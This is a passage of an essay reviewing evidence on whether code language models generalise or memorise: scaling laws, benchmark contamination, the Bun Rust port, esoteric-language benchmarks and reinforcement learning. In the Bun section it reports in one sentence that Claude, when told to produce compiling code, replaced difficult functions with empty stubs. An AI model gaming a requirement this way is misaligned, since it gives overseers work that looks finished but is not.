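Two teams published papers called *Scaling Laws for Code* in 2025. The October paper, which compared Hoffmann's formula with its rival Farseer, trained 117 models on public code from GitHub and measured their loss on closed-source production code, which the models were unlikely to have seen. In a larger run, a model with 2.3 billion parameters and 341 billion training tokens reached a loss of 0.254 nats per token, which means the typical probability of the right token was 78%. The refitted scaling law implies 14% for Chinchilla on general text, but the comparison is rough because the tokenisers and test texts differ.

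How close 0.254 is to the entropy floor depends on the formula. Hoffmann's formula puts the floor at 0.219, which leaves an excess of 0.035 nats. Farseer puts it at zero, making the excess the whole 0.254, about seven times as much. The researchers checked both formulas against three runs they had not used for fitting. Hoffmann's formula overestimated the loss each time, by 1.7% to 3.5%, while Farseer was within about 1%. This suggests that 0.219 is too high, but accurate predictions for three somewhat larger runs are weak evidence about the loss at infinite scale.

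Even the smaller excess allows large gaps in skill. By the bound derived earlier, a model with an overall excess of 0.035 nats per token could have an excess of 3.5 nats on each token that depends on some skill, if those tokens make up 1% of the code. On those tokens, it would typically give the right token a probability of only 3%.

The researchers also found that code needs more training text per parameter than English does. With the same compute, 150 tokens per parameter gave a lower loss than 20, the usual recommendation for English. They attribute this to repetition. A model learns the common constructions early, and after that most of the code it trains on contains little that is new. Adding more ordinary GitHub code is therefore an inefficient way to teach rare cases.

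The December paper *Scaling Laws for Code* trained 420 models, each on one of seven languages, and estimated the floor on the loss for each language. C# had the lowest floor, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. The paper suggests that strict languages are more predictable because they leave programmers fewer ways to write the same thing.

In a second experiment, with 128 billion training tokens per model, the loss was about 0.34 nats for C#, 0.4 for Rust and Go, 0.5 for TypeScript and JavaScript, and 0.75 for Python. Java had the highest loss, at either 0.79 or 0.90 (the paper's table and text give different values), which is puzzling because its estimated floor is among the lowest.

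C# programs contain many brackets, type names and other tokens that the compiler requires, which are easy to predict and lower the average loss. The figures above therefore do not mean that models know C# twice as well as Python. When the same researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on all seven languages, it solved 37% of a set of programming problems in C# and 34% in Python, a much smaller difference than the losses suggest.

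Some of what a model learns from one language helps with another. Models trained on a mixture of Java and C# had a 21% lower loss on Java than models trained twice on the same Java code. Python was an exception, since adding any language except Java slightly raised its loss. This transfer is evidence against pure recall, because a model can't predict Java just by repeating C# it has memorised. But the researchers describe a corpus with parallel versions of the same programs in different languages, so a model may have benefited from having already seen a program in another language.

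### Names, comments and behaviour

The loss that remains on code is a mixture of things that nobody could predict and things that a reader could work out. Take a short Python program:

```python
prices = [3, 5, 9]
total = sum(prices)
print(total)  # prints 17
```

The programmer's choice of names and decision to add a comment contribute to the entropy floor, but the 17 follows from the lines above it. If a model gives 17 a low probability, almost all of the loss on that token is excess.

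Source code seldom records what a program does when it runs, such as what it prints, so a model can be wrong about a program's output without any effect on its loss. The exceptions are mainly comments, worked examples in documentation and the expected values in tests.

Suppose one token in 1,000 records a result of this kind, and a model's loss on each such token is 3 nats. Learning to run programs perfectly would then lower its average loss only from 0.254 to 0.251 nats. The two scaling studies report averages over all tokens, so they can't show whether a falling loss reflects better running of programs or better guesses at names.

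### Changing a familiar rule

One way to separate recall from understanding is to change a rule that the model has seen in use millions of times. Miceli-Barone and others did this in 2023 with valid Python. The language allows a program to reassign its built-in functions, as in this line:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

After a line of Python that swaps `len` and `print`, correct code has to use `len` to print text and `print` to measure length. Models tended to use the names in the ordinary way, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. A likely reason is that such lines are very rare on GitHub, so a larger model has only learned the normal meaning of `print` more firmly. Larger models normally have a lower loss on code, so a lower loss probably went with worse answers on this test.

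Wu and others, also in 2023, asked models to imagine a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, so that `[10, 20, 30][1]` is 10 rather than 20. The models did worse than with normal numbering, although a programmer would only need to be a little more careful. This is a weaker objection to completeness than the swapped names, because a language that counts from 1 is not Python, and a model could handle every valid Python program and still fail this test. But the result does suggest that the models had not learned indexing as a general rule whose starting point they could change.

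Both tests used models that are now several generations old. Current models can reason at length before answering, which should make both tasks much easier, so these results are poor evidence of what current models can do.

### Rewording the problem

A milder test keeps the rules and changes only the wording. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied it to eight open code models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 33 billion parameters. Their premise is that memorised answers are brittle. When they slightly corrupted a Shakespeare poem, GPT-4o's ability to continue it collapsed, but its performance declined gradually with a recent BBC text that could not have been in its training data.

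They measured this brittleness, which they call sensitivity, in three steps:

1. They made five increasingly altered versions of each problem. For problems stated in English, a language model paraphrased the description. For problems that consisted of code, they gave more and more of the variables random names. Neither change affects the right answer.
2. They had the code model answer each version several times.
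3. They compared its answers with a reference answer and recorded the largest drop in performance between one version and the next.

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on the original problem and 0.88, 0.85, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36 on the altered versions. Its sensitivity is 0.45, the drop from 0.85 to 0.40. A model that declined evenly from 0.90 to 0.40 would have a sensitivity of 0.10, despite losing almost as much overall.

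| Task | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Below 0.4 for most models on most benchmarks; about 0.8 for StarCoder on APPS |
| Summarising code | Typically below 0.3 |
| Writing tests | Typically 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Repairing bugs | 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J; 0.5 to 0.8 on other benchmarks |
| Finding security flaws | Below 0.1 on CVEFixes; 0.4 to 0.8 on other benchmarks |

Paraphrasing basic programming problems hurt models' performance less than it should have if they were mainly reciting stored solutions. The performance of Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama changed least. The clearest sign of memorisation is StarCoder's result on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems that was part of StarCoder's training data.

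The method appears to have worked in that case, but it can evidently miss problems that a model has seen. StarCoder's training data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and Djiré and colleagues report no similar jump on it.

A high score is ambiguous too. Djiré and colleagues point out that it may come from a gap in the model's knowledge, which can also make the model fail when the wording changes. They also measure performance by how closely an answer's text matches the reference, so a model that switches to a different but equally correct program may appear to have got worse.

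The low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes were surprising, because many researchers suspect that models have seen both. Djiré and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign of real generalisation, but they also offer another explanation. A model that has seen an item many times may learn to tolerate small changes to it but still fail when the changes are larger. A model that was already bad at the task would also look stable, because its performance could not fall much further.

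The study is reasonable evidence that these models did not depend on the exact wording of basic problems, but it can't show how they solved them. A program with new variable names still does the same thing, so a model might work through its behaviour or just recognise a familiar algorithm. Telling these apart requires changing what the program does, which Djiré and colleagues leave for future work.

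### Benchmarks that models have seen

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering released in August 2024, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report or a request for a change, along with the code as it was at the time, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it.

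OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Faults like this make models look less skilled than they are. (The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems in the audit. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set.)

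Having seen the solutions has the opposite effect. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models in different ways to test what they had memorised about the problems. Given a short piece of one bug report, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of its description and solution. OpenAI gives examples but no overall rate, so it isn't clear how much of the benchmark each model had memorised.

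Faulty tests can also favour memorised solutions. If a test requires a name that the description omits, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while one that works out its own will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

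If recall accounts for all 31, it added six percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. The best published score on the benchmark rose by the same amount, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before the audit. Recall could therefore explain a rise that a forecaster might have attributed to growing skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because no model could recite a complete fix from it, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had gone from solving 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months.

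One of OpenAI's two reviews counted 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, so a model that solved only sound tasks would score at most 73%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which makes models look more skilled than they are. On others, a model might have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code or remembered it from training.

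So faulty tests can raise or lower a score, while familiar solutions raise it. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to correct for them. Even quickly rising scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how far a model generalises.

### Half a million lines without a model answer

Recall is a much less plausible explanation for success on large projects that nobody had done before. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript and building JavaScript applications. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how copies of Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Most of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the translation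 by hand, and that using Claude cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not independent. But the resulting program is in public use. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about language models, searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including some from Bun.

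The models had a lot of help:

- The Zig code already specified what every part of the new program had to do.
- Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A second document set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
- Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, were in TypeScript and worked on the new version too.
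- The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the models then fixed file by file.
- About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at least two others reviewed each change with instructions to look for faults.
- Sumner monitored the process and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When he asked for code that compiled, for instance, Claude started replacing difficult functions with empty ones.

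The first complete draft did not work. Sumner describes one mistake that compiled and looked plausible, in which the new code told a system library to close a connection, then freed the connection's memory before the library had finished with it. A reviewing copy of Claude caught this. When the full test suite first ran on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed; two days later, 23 did. All the tests passed before Sumner merged the new code, and he reports that none were skipped or deleted.

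The port still introduced 19 known faults. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Bun's Zig code, `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the expression from the released program. The models had copied a line in which that expression also updated a list of files, so the update still worked in the developers' test builds but not in the released program.

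We would expect this kind of mistake from a model that relies on surface resemblance. But 19 faults is about one per 28,000 lines of the original. Even with compilers, tests and reviewers removing many others, a model that knew only what Rust code usually looks like would be unlikely to do this well.

The models could not have memorised a Rust version of Bun, because none existed. They had probably seen Bun's public Zig code, and had certainly seen a great many common pieces of Rust. They may therefore have recalled much of what they wrote, but recall alone can't explain how they produced half a million lines that fit together and behave like the original.

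That is strong evidence of generalisation, but not of full generalisation. The models did not have to design Bun or get the code right the first time. A model that gets one line in a hundred wrong can finish a project like this if something else finds its mistakes. Without a test suite, the same error rate would leave about 5,000 wrong lines in a program of Bun's size.

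## Can models program in languages they have hardly seen?

The models that translated Bun had been trained on a lot of Rust. A stricter test uses a language that hardly appears in a model's training data. Someone who has learned to program, and not just to write Python, knows how to sort a list and can work out from a manual how to do it in a new language. If a model's low loss on code comes from general knowledge of programming, the model should be able to do the same.

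### Five strange languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests this with esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. The table gives figures from the paper's revised version, which counts GitHub repositories as of 4 May 2026.

| Language | How a program works | Repositories | Most problems any model solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 80 |
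| Brainfuck | Eight commands move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks spell out the commands | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and the program can run through them in any of four directions | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | Functions act on other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | Characters in a play hold numbers and change them through dialogue | 11 | 2 |

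By these counts, Brainfuck is about 340 times rarer than Python. A follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), counted files instead and found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. If the files are equally long, an excess loss of 5 nats on every Brainfuck token would add only 0.00005 nats to a model's average loss on the two languages together. Learning Brainfuck therefore lowers the pre-training loss very little, and a model that programs well in it probably learned most of that skill from other languages.

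This Python program reads two digits typed side by side and prints their sum, so that `34` gives `7`:

```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

In Brainfuck, `>` and `<` move to the next or previous memory cell, and `+` and `-` change the current cell by one. A comma reads a character and a full stop prints one. Square brackets repeat whatever is between them for as long as the current cell is not 0. Any other text is a comment, so the following is a complete program:

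```
,>,              read two characters into cells 0 and 1
[<+>-]           add cell 1 to cell 0
++++++           put 6 in cell 1
[<-------->-]    subtract 8 from cell 0 six times
<.               print cell 0
```

Computers store the character 3 as the number 51 and the character 4 as 52. Adding them gives 103, and subtracting 48 gives 55, which is the character 7. But if the input is `57`, the program prints `<` instead of 12, because 12 takes two characters. The benchmark's version of this problem includes 999 + 1 and −50 + −25, so a correct program has to read, add and print numbers digit by digit and keep track of the signs.

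The 80 problems come in four levels of 20. The easiest include repeating a line of text, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six of the problem's tests. Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included a description of the language.

Leading models score 85–95% on standard Python benchmarks. On these 80 problems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every one in both Python and JavaScript, while Qwen3 and Kimi missed one in each language. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problem above the easiest level. The models could clearly produce the algorithms, but they usually failed to express them in an unfamiliar language.

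### Five ways of asking

Sharma and Chopra gave each model its problems in five ways:

- with the description of the language alone
- with three solved examples as well
- with up to five chances to revise the program after seeing its test results
- with the same chances, plus written advice from a second model
- with three models dividing the work, one to plan, one to write the code and one to criticise it

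Test results helped most. They raised GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck from two problems to five. Advice from a second model added nothing to them.

The solved examples made no significant difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points. The gain in their table of results is smaller, at 0.25 points, since the number of problems solved across all models and languages rose from 26 to 31 out of 2,000.

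That result is suspiciously low. Sharma and Chopra say that the examples don't give away any answers, but their appendix lists three of the benchmark's own problems as the examples for each language. Copying those programs would have solved three problems per language, or 75 across the five models and five languages. Either the appendix is wrong, or the models failed to reproduce programs that were already in their prompts, in which case some of the failures had little to do with understanding the language.

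Every model scored zero in Whitespace, with or without examples, which raises the same doubt. Sharma and Chopra checked whether tokenisers merge blank characters in a way that makes the language impossible to write, and found that current ones can represent a correct program exactly. They blame the models' habit of adding visible text, such as an English introduction, which their interpreter rejected. Yet by their own description of Whitespace, an interpreter should ignore visible characters, though the spaces in the English would still have corrupted the program. Apart from being written in blank characters, Whitespace is a fairly conventional language whose commands put numbers on a stack and take them off. The zero scores show that the models couldn't format their answers, but are little evidence of whether they could program in the language.

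### Rare or just difficult?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to how rare the languages are. But rarity doesn't explain why the models scored highest in Befunge-98, which has fewer repositories than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck. A simpler explanation is that Befunge has commands for reading and printing whole numbers, while a Brainfuck program has to build them from single characters.

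The languages are also hard by design. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open problems in mathematics, so difficulty alone should not lower scores this much. This is not very convincing, because an olympiad problem needs a clever idea, whereas a long Brainfuck program needs thousands of symbols in the right order, with no names to show what each cell holds. Their comparison with Rust is better. Models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python but was designed for practical use. That suggests moderate rarity does little harm, but Rust is far more common than any of these five languages.

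There is no human baseline either. One of the researchers solved most of the problems in all five languages using only the description in the prompts and an interpreter. This shows that the description was sufficient, but not how well a typical programmer would do. The comparison is also uneven because the researcher could keep testing a program until it worked, while the models had at most five revisions and no tools.

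More attempts without feedback helped only a little, and much less than tools did. When Sharma and Chopra sampled eight answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right, GPT-5.4's score in Befunge rose from 5.0% to 8.8%.

### Agents that write programs to write programs

In the follow-up, Sharma and colleagues gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could keep its files from one problem to the next. It could test its programs without limit but could submit only three answers per problem. It never saw the scoring tests. The table shows how many problems each agent solved.

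| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 had solved no more than five Brainfuck problems and no Whitespace problems in the first study, so the earlier scores were below the limit of what the model could do. Most of the agents did worst in Brainfuck, even though it is the most common of the four languages. This is further evidence that a language's difficulty matters as well as its rarity.

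The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. When Opus 4.6 reached the problem of adding two integers, it first wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters, which passed. The generator works like a small compiler:

1. It gives names to the memory cells, so that the agent can refer to a digit or a sign without remembering where it is.
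2. It keeps track of which cell the Brainfuck program is on. To get from cell 3 to cell 20, Python works out that this takes seventeen `>` symbols and writes them.
3. It has functions for basic operations such as clearing or copying a cell, each of which writes the necessary symbols.
4. It combines these into larger functions, for instance to add two numbers digit by digit.

Opus reused these functions on later problems. The instructions had not suggested any of this, though they included short Brainfuck patterns for tasks such as copying a cell. GPT-5.4 built a very similar generator.

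To find out how much this mattered, Sharma and colleagues had the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly.

| How the agent produced Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| Directly | 27 | 29 |

Scores on Befunge-98 also fell sharply. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers enforced the rule by removing command-line access, which the agents could have used for other things. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems by writing the code directly, nearly six times its best score in the first study. Much of that improvement probably came from being able to work for longer and to keep notes and files.

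Sharma and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what the agents did in Whitespace. On their website, they say that the agents solved the problems without building generators and that forbidding generators made hardly any difference. But in the paper's appendix, they say that any Whitespace program needs a generator, and describe an 84-line one that Opus wrote before its first problem in the language. If the website is right, models can write Whitespace directly, and it would be even harder to attribute the zeros in the first study to ignorance of the language.

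### Does a generator avoid the test?

With a generator, most of the work is in Python, which the model knows extremely well. Only a few low-level functions, which write short pieces of Brainfuck, depend on the new language. The agent has arguably avoided the test by changing it into a familiar one.

Sonnet 4.6 is good at Python but solved only 12 Brainfuck problems, which suggests that writing a Python program to generate the Brainfuck is not easy either. Sharma and colleagues gave Sonnet and two other agents written advice to build such a generator, with details of how to lay out the memory and do arithmetic. In a separate run, they also supplied working Python functions for generating Brainfuck, but no solutions to the problems.

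| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved | With written advice | With advice and working functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

So Sonnet could use the functions but apparently couldn't build them well enough, even when told to. Opus and GPT-5.4 could. Building them requires working out how to do decimal arithmetic with very simple operations. It also requires understanding exactly what Brainfuck's commands do, because a mistake in the function that copies a cell will break every program that uses it.

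This should count as generalisation. Someone who asks for a working Brainfuck program gets one. Human programmers also rely on compilers, because writing long programs in machine code is error-prone. Recognising that a language is too awkward to write by hand, and building a tool to generate it, is a general programming skill. If the domain is programming as a whole, GPT-5.4 did almost everything these problems required.

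This is not full generalisation, though. When GPT-5.4 had to write Brainfuck directly, it solved 36% of the problems, compared with 100% in Python, so it doesn't have the same command of a rare language as of a common one. Generators also suit Brainfuck particularly well, because it has only eight commands to learn. A company's internal language might have hundreds of functions, each with its own exceptions, and an agent that generated code in it would still have to learn them.

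*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) also found that coding agents often try out a solution in Python when the task calls for an unfamiliar language, and that they repeatedly write code in those languages that doesn't compile. An agent with a compiler can correct these errors, but they suggest that it knows the languages less well than Python.

### What this means for the loss

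The six agents were within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, yet their average scores here ranged from 11% to nearly 100%. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' losses, so outsiders can't check whether the stronger agents had a lower loss on code. The models also differ in their later training, so these scores aren't enough to show that a lower loss took the strongest models past a threshold from recalling Python to understanding programming.

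The contrast with ordinary benchmarks is also smaller than it appears from the SWE-bench figure. Memorisation and faulty tests distort scores on SWE-bench Verified. The same agents were 33 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and 43.5 points apart on LiveCodeBench, which uses competition problems.

It is also unclear how much of these languages the models had already seen. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a month before the benchmark appeared, so the model is unlikely to have trained on the benchmark. But it had probably seen some Brainfuck, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were new to the agents. The low scores will also soon be out of date, since developers have already replaced the strongest models in both studies.

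A new but ordinary language would be a cleaner test. It could have variables, loops and functions like Python's, but with different names and some different rules, so that a failure would be hard to blame on invisible characters or endless counting. A 2025 workshop paper by Michael Wang and others came closer to such a test by trying models on four obscure languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a far larger gain than in their own study. They attribute the gain to Pyth's similarity to Python. If they are right, models can learn a new language from a few examples when it resembles one they know, though the models still got more than two-thirds of the answers wrong.

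To separate the effects of a language's rarity and difficulty, Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training. If models that had never seen the language did nearly as well as models that had seen a lot of it, the low scores in Brainfuck would mostly be due to how awkward Brainfuck is. A large gap would mean models still need many examples of a language before they can apply their knowledge of programming to it.

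## Does reinforcement learning take generalisation in code beyond pre-training?

Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, which also teaches a model to program. The model writes programs, a computer runs them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Two models with the same pre-training loss can therefore end up with very different skills.

This weakens the claim less if the extra training only helps a model more reliably apply what it already knew, because pre-training loss could still set the limit on its ability. If the training teaches the model new methods, a forecast based on pre-training loss leaves out part of what determines that ability.

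### Learning from programs that run

A typical training step goes like this:

1. The model receives a programming problem and writes several programs. *ExecVerify* (2026), for example, samples eight for each problem and trains for 500 steps.
2. A computer runs each program on a set of tests.
3. Each program gets a reward, usually 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Some developers, including ExecVerify's, use the share of tests passed instead.
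4. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, each of those two scores about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6.
5. The algorithm changes the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the tokens in the programs with positive scores, and less likely to write the others.

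If all eight programs fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

This procedure increases the average reward, which does not depend on what human programmers write, so there is no reason for the loss on ordinary code to fall as well. It may even rise. For example, at a point where one programmer in fifty makes an off-by-one error, a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.098 nats. If reinforcement learning lowers the model's probability for the error from 2% to 0.01%, the model writes better code, but its average loss at that point rises to 0.184 nats. Developers can limit this drift by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but many leave it out.

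Running programs also provides information about their behaviour, which is scarce in pre-training text.

### Ahead at one attempt, behind at 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce. They compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and a large k also counts problems the model solves only occasionally.

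A model can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

Training makes the model seven times as accurate on a single attempt. But over 256 attempts, a model with a 1% chance of solving B on each attempt will solve it at least once 92% of the time, while one with a 0.01% chance will do so only 2.5% of the time.

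Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and image-based problems. The table shows one of their runs, in which they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
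| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so most of the later improvement did not generalise. The fall in pass@256 was small at first, and around that stage three of the five other algorithms tested matched or slightly exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on new problems.

Code is a more reliable test than mathematics because a lucky guess can match a numerical answer but will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested CodeR1-Zero on LiveCodeBench. Its developers had trained the model for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. In the part of the benchmark for which Yue and colleagues list individual results, the model could solve 23 problems before reinforcement learning and 20 afterwards. It could solve one new problem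 but could no longer solve four of the original 23.

They also checked how likely the starting model was to produce the trained model's answers. It gave them high probabilities, similar to those it gave its own typical answers, which suggests that training had not introduced new ways of reasoning. But this check used only two mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each.

### Is the crossover real?

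*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) shows that pass@k curves can be misleading. Estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang used a method that accounts for this to test nine publicly available models, including four that Yue's team had used as evidence. Only one met the standard for a crossover, and only narrowly. None did after Yang corrected for the number of comparisons.

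The limit on answer length also matters, because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one starting model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% after reinforcement learning. There was no crossover at that limit, but a clear one at 32,000 tokens, when the starting model had room to finish.

With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found that two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters did not fall measurably behind within 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, Yang trained a small model with reinforcement learning in four ways. All four versions fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

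So the effect is real in some models, but Yang's explanation differs from Yue's. On average, reinforcement learning made hard problems easier. The losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On these, the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. It is hard to predict which problems training will help or harm. For example, the starting model solved each of two mathematics competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the number of successful attempts rose to 105 on one problem and fell to zero on the other.

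*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that if a model's strategies are specialised enough, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. Strategies are specialised enough if, for instance, each works only on its own problems, but not merely if each is the best one for some problem. The theorem doesn't apply if one strategy works better than the others on every problem. A general rule for a domain would be such a strategy, so the trade-off doesn't rule out full generalisation.

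Mingjie Liu and others (2025) reply to Yue more directly. Their method, ProRL, continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and they report gains on tasks where the starting model fails however many attempts it gets. The main examples are puzzles with letters arranged in a grid. ProRL's model is also one of the two small models that Yang found falling behind on competition mathematics. The two results are compatible, since a model can learn to solve new puzzles and become unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

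### From no solutions to nearly all of them

Large collections of problems make it hard to tell whether a model has learned a new method. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems grouped into families that each need a particular skill.

One group comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a row of coloured marks. A program can remove the front mark and send the robot in a direction based on that mark's colour, or add a mark at the back. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these programs and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pre-training. In the HAS family, the program must accept a robot only if its row contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

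They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, which solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts each. They trained it on 742 puzzles and tested it on another 100. The model learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, because none of its programs passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but then progress stopped, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

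Sun and colleagues succeeded by combining the two, starting with partial credit and then switching to pass or fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. The success rate then rose sharply, and by the end the model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but unlike the networks that learned modular arithmetic, this model was still failing on its training puzzles during the plateau. A simpler explanation for the plateau is that successes were rare. Each step used 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.1% would give less than one correct program per step on average. Every success makes the next one more likely, so the success rate can appear flat for a long time and then rise suddenly.

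The starting model may have been able to solve the puzzles occasionally, even though it scored zero. If it solved a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts on average, it would still have a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. But even then, nobody could have found the solutions by testing the starting model in the usual way.

The model never produced a correct program on a harder family, PREPEND, even with partial credit. On HAS, it could succeed without partial credit if it first trained on related puzzles about matching patterns, but not if it first trained on puzzles of similar difficulty about reading colours as binary numbers. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found no consistent benefit from partial credit across several models and two algorithms. Partial credit may help mainly when a model would otherwise get no reward.

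### How far the new skill reaches

Sun and colleagues measured transfer using programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. They trained the same model on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. Training accuracy jumped to about 70% near step 200. They then tested the model on three kinds of new problem.

| Test | Share solved after training |
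|---|---|
| New basic problems | 70–85% |
| Easy variants, slightly harder than in training | 50–75% |
| Medium variants | 15–50% |
| Hard variants | Below 10% |
| Two skills combined, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever | Near zero |

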